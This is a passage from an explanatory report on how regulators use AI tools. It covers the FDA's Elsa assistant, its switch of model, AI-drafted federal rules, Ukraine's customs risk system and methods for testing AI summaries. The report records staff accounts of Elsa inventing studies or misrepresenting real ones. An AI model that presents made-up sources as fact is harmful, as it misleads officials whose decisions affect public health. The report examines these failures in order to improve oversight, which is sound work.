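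The regulators acknowledge that reference answers take a long time to write and that the method works best when the requirements are easy to state. This is easier for a question with one right answer, such as a filing deadline, than for one on which experienced officials may disagree, such as whether a company's explanation is convincing. Outsiders can copy the method, but they cannot tell how well the tools performed because the DRCF gives no pass rates or thresholds.

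### Elsa and the invented studies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched an assistant called Elsa for all its staff in June 2025. The FDA announced that Elsa would help them with reading and writing tasks, such as summarising reports of side effects or comparing product labels. The agency was also using Elsa to identify high-priority inspection targets. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, reported that some employees found Elsa accurate and helpful while others had received wrong answers.

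Later that month the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. A hallucination is false text that a model presents as fact. According to Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025), he later clarified that this applied only when staff used Elsa with document libraries, and that it could otherwise hallucinate like any other large language model.

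Even the narrower claim is too strong. Requiring a citation gives the reader something to check, but the cited document may not support the sentence. The UK regulators' account of their experience with a similar method is more believable, particularly since they had no reason to exaggerate its faults.

In July 2025 CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Three had found Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, helpful for work such as meeting notes, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. However, Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three employees said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One of them said that anything they didn't have time to double-check was "unreliable". According to Futurism, this checking took extra time.

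Walsh acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. He had already said that the FDA used training and pop-up messages to tell staff to verify Elsa's output, and that many people review anything the agency publishes.

Six interviews cannot show how common the errors were among roughly 6,000 weekly users, or whether any error affected a drug decision. Walsh's point about several layers of review is reasonable, but each reviewer may assume that an earlier one looked up the sources. The FDA could find out whether this happens by asking reviewers to record which citations they opened.

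### A new model under the same name

In early 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, cut off its staff's access to Claude, a model made by Anthropic. President Trump had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. A department spokesperson confirmed the ban to Fierce Biotech (*HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*). The FDA's AI tool, Elsa, had been built on Claude, and *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) describes the change as sudden. The FDA told staff in a notice on an internal website that Google's Gemini would become the primary model.

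An unnamed FDA employee quoted in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* said that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts and that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". This is one person's estimate, and some of the skill should carry over. But a prompt refined on one model may give worse results on another, and staff would not be able to tell from the name "Elsa" that the model had changed.

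Version 4.0 of Elsa, released in May 2026, can generate documents and lets staff build their own agents. The FDA has also begun to connect Elsa to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 data sources, so staff no longer have to upload documents to each chat. Athni, in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns that retrieval errors could now spread through the whole review process. He adds that reviewers may lose the skill of reading evidence themselves, and that sudden job cuts could leave too few people to check the output. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began to rehire some of them the following month.

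The FDA states that human experts verify all inputs, analysis and use of outputs, but only a check of finished work could show whether staff follow this policy. The law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* covers a legal conference in May 2026 where officials gave more detail. They said the agency has an automated test, REN Bench, that compares model output with the agency's own datasets. They also reported 98% accuracy for AI-assisted redaction of confidential information. As with targeting, accuracy can mislead if few passages are confidential, so companies need to know what share of their confidential information the tool fails to redact.

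At the same conference, Steven Musser of the FDA's foods programme said that AI may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without judging which studies were sound. Better citations would not remove this limit. AI's answers can also vary from one query to the next.

FDA officials acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about promotional material, although the agency had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement. A company that receives such a letter should be able to find out which passages a person checked. The FDA is also using AI to pick low-risk facilities for shorter, one-day inspections. As with any targeting model, some of those facilities need to be randomly selected for a full inspection.

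Responsibility for these tools has been unsettled. By July 2026 the FDA commissioner, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left, and Bilodeau (2026) reported doubts about who governed AI across the agency in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming* reports that the FDA then created a deputy commissioner post for technology and AI.

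In November the agency described its staff's use of AI as "assistive" and said that two councils oversee and support it. Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) lists import screening among the uses the foods programme intends, without a date. (A September 2026 executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the new term on FDA (2026) pages does not mean a new technology.)

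### Draft rules in 20 minutes

California's legislature used AI to draft a resolution in 2023, according to the OECD. The US Transportation Department has a more ambitious plan, to draft federal regulations with a version of Gemini. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six unnamed employees.

More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned rule. Another employee said it seemed to lack the legal text itself. The presenter expected staff to catch any hallucinations.

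According to notes of a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. He added, "We want good enough." An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

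The notes are good evidence of what the department's leaders wanted, but neither the notes nor the interviews show how good a finished rule would be. The courts may eventually test that. US judges can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they often look closely for factual and logical errors in the agency's reasons (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*).

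The 20-minute figure also excludes the time needed to check the draft. If a draft makes 200 factual or legal statements and each takes five minutes to verify, checking takes about 17 hours, or 50 times as long as drafting. That may still be much faster than writing the rule by hand, but the department needs people to do the checking, and it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

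Proofreading would not be enough, because a well-written draft can hide that nobody has chosen between the policy options. Officials could first write down what the rule should require, which evidence supports it and which alternatives they rejected. The model would then draft the rule from that record, and a court could see that people had made the decision.

### Two signals before a control in Ukraine

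Ukraine's customs service limits what its AI can trigger. According to SUD.UA, a 2025 design for the service's automated risk management system combines two sources, one of which is an AI tool that examines individual items of data. The service did not consider the tool's findings reliable enough on their own, so at first they appeared only as remarks for an officer's attention and could not justify a control, such as an inspection.

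Separately, data analysis software sorts past clearances into groups every day and marks those whose combinations of features suggest violations. The service calls these "red clusters". If the AI tool flags a shipment that also falls in a red cluster, the system can now order a control. SUD.UA describes the tool only as AI, but the design would suit a language model that reads descriptions of goods, because a plausible remark from the model would not be enough on its own to stop a parcel.

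In an invented example of what the second signal adds, 200 of 10,000 parcels are falsely declared. The AI tool flags 60% of the falsely declared parcels and 5% of the honestly declared ones, while red clusters contain 50% of the falsely declared parcels and 8% of the honestly declared ones.

| What triggers a control | Parcels selected | False ones found | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
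| An AI remark alone | 610 | 120 | 20% | 60% |
| Both signals, if their mistakes are unrelated | 99 | 60 | 61% | 30% |
| Both signals, if half of the AI tool's false alarms are in red clusters | 305 | 60 | 20% | 30% |

If the two methods make unrelated mistakes, relying on their agreement triples the hit rate but loses half the finds. Customs loses the same finds and gains no accuracy if the methods share their mistakes, which could happen if both reacted to the same vague word, such as "gift", in honest senders' descriptions. The service should therefore measure how often both are wrong about the same parcels before treating their agreement as strong evidence.

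It should also inspect a random sample of the parcels that have only an AI remark. In the example, 60 of these 511 parcels are false, so 50 inspections would find about six. Without these inspections, a new type of fraud might never trigger a control, because the clusters come from past clearances.

The service had begun testing its first risk profile of this kind and planned to keep it if the results were good. It expected the method to be especially useful for taxing international post and express parcels, where its usual risk methods might not work well enough.

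### Errors in sentences and citations

A targeting model produces one result per shipment, and an inspection shows whether it was right. An AI-generated summary can contain dozens of statements and several types of error, so a single hit rate cannot describe its accuracy, and each type of error needs its own check.

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The summary cites a study that does not exist | Software looks up every citation |
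| Unsupported statement | The study is real but tested only adults, and the summary applies it to children | A person reads the cited passage |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a safety warning | An expert lists the file's main points before reading the summary |
| Poor weighing of evidence | Many weak studies outweigh a few sound ones | An expert judges the studies without the summary |

Software can do the first check on every document at little cost, and that check would catch the invented studies that FDA staff described. The last two checks take the most time because the reviewer has to read the original file to find what the summary leaves out.

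Small error rates add up over a long document. If each statement has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a report with 100 statements has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Agencies should also grade errors by their consequences, since a wrong dose matters more than a misspelt company name.

Models can also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, while the other gives 2 wrong answers and declines 38. The first leaves staff with 12 times as many errors to catch, so an agency should count wrong answers and refusals separately.

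### Testing with old files

An agency can test a model's summaries on closed cases where specialists have agreed on the facts. A food regulator might use 300 old import files, each with a list of the points a good summary must contain. As in the test suggested for a tariff chatbot, the agency should include some questions that the model ought to decline. It should also remove the final decision from each file, because a model that can read the outcome may repeat it.

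One attempt per question is not enough, because a model's answers vary. A model that gets a question wrong one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single attempt but only a 33% chance of passing five in a row. The pass threshold also has to reflect how serious the consequences of an error would be. If a model makes no serious errors in 100 files, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. If it makes none in 300 files, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

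#### Reviewing finished work

Checking a sample of finished documents can show which errors get past the staff who use the tool, while a test set only measures the tool's performance under test conditions. Each month, an expert from another team could compare 50 randomly chosen approved documents with their sources. If four contained a serious error, the estimated rate would be 8%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 19%. With a range that wide, the agency would need several months of results to detect anything but a large change.

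The agency can measure how well the first reviewers work by planting errors in some drafts. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors and 35 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers catch 70% of errors, so the drafts probably contained about 50 real errors, of which reviewers missed about 15. The agency would need to remove the planted errors that reviewers missed before anyone uses the documents. Planting errors would also be a way to carry out the regular checks on reviewers that New Zealand's guidance recommends.

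#### Retesting after each update

After each update, the agency should compare the old and new versions file by file. Suppose the old version passes 270 of 300 files and the new one passes 276, including 18 that the old one failed, but fails 12 that the old one passed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the improvement may not be real. The 12 new failures matter more than the total. If most of them concern undeclared allergens, the agency should not use the new version for allergen checks until staff have changed the prompts and tested it again.

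An agency can use its contract to ask for notice of updates, but the FDA's switch came from a political order that no contract with a supplier could have prevented. It is safer to keep a second model tested and ready, with prompts that work on it. Every document should also record the model version and prompt behind it, so that staff who later find a fault can trace the other documents it may have affected.
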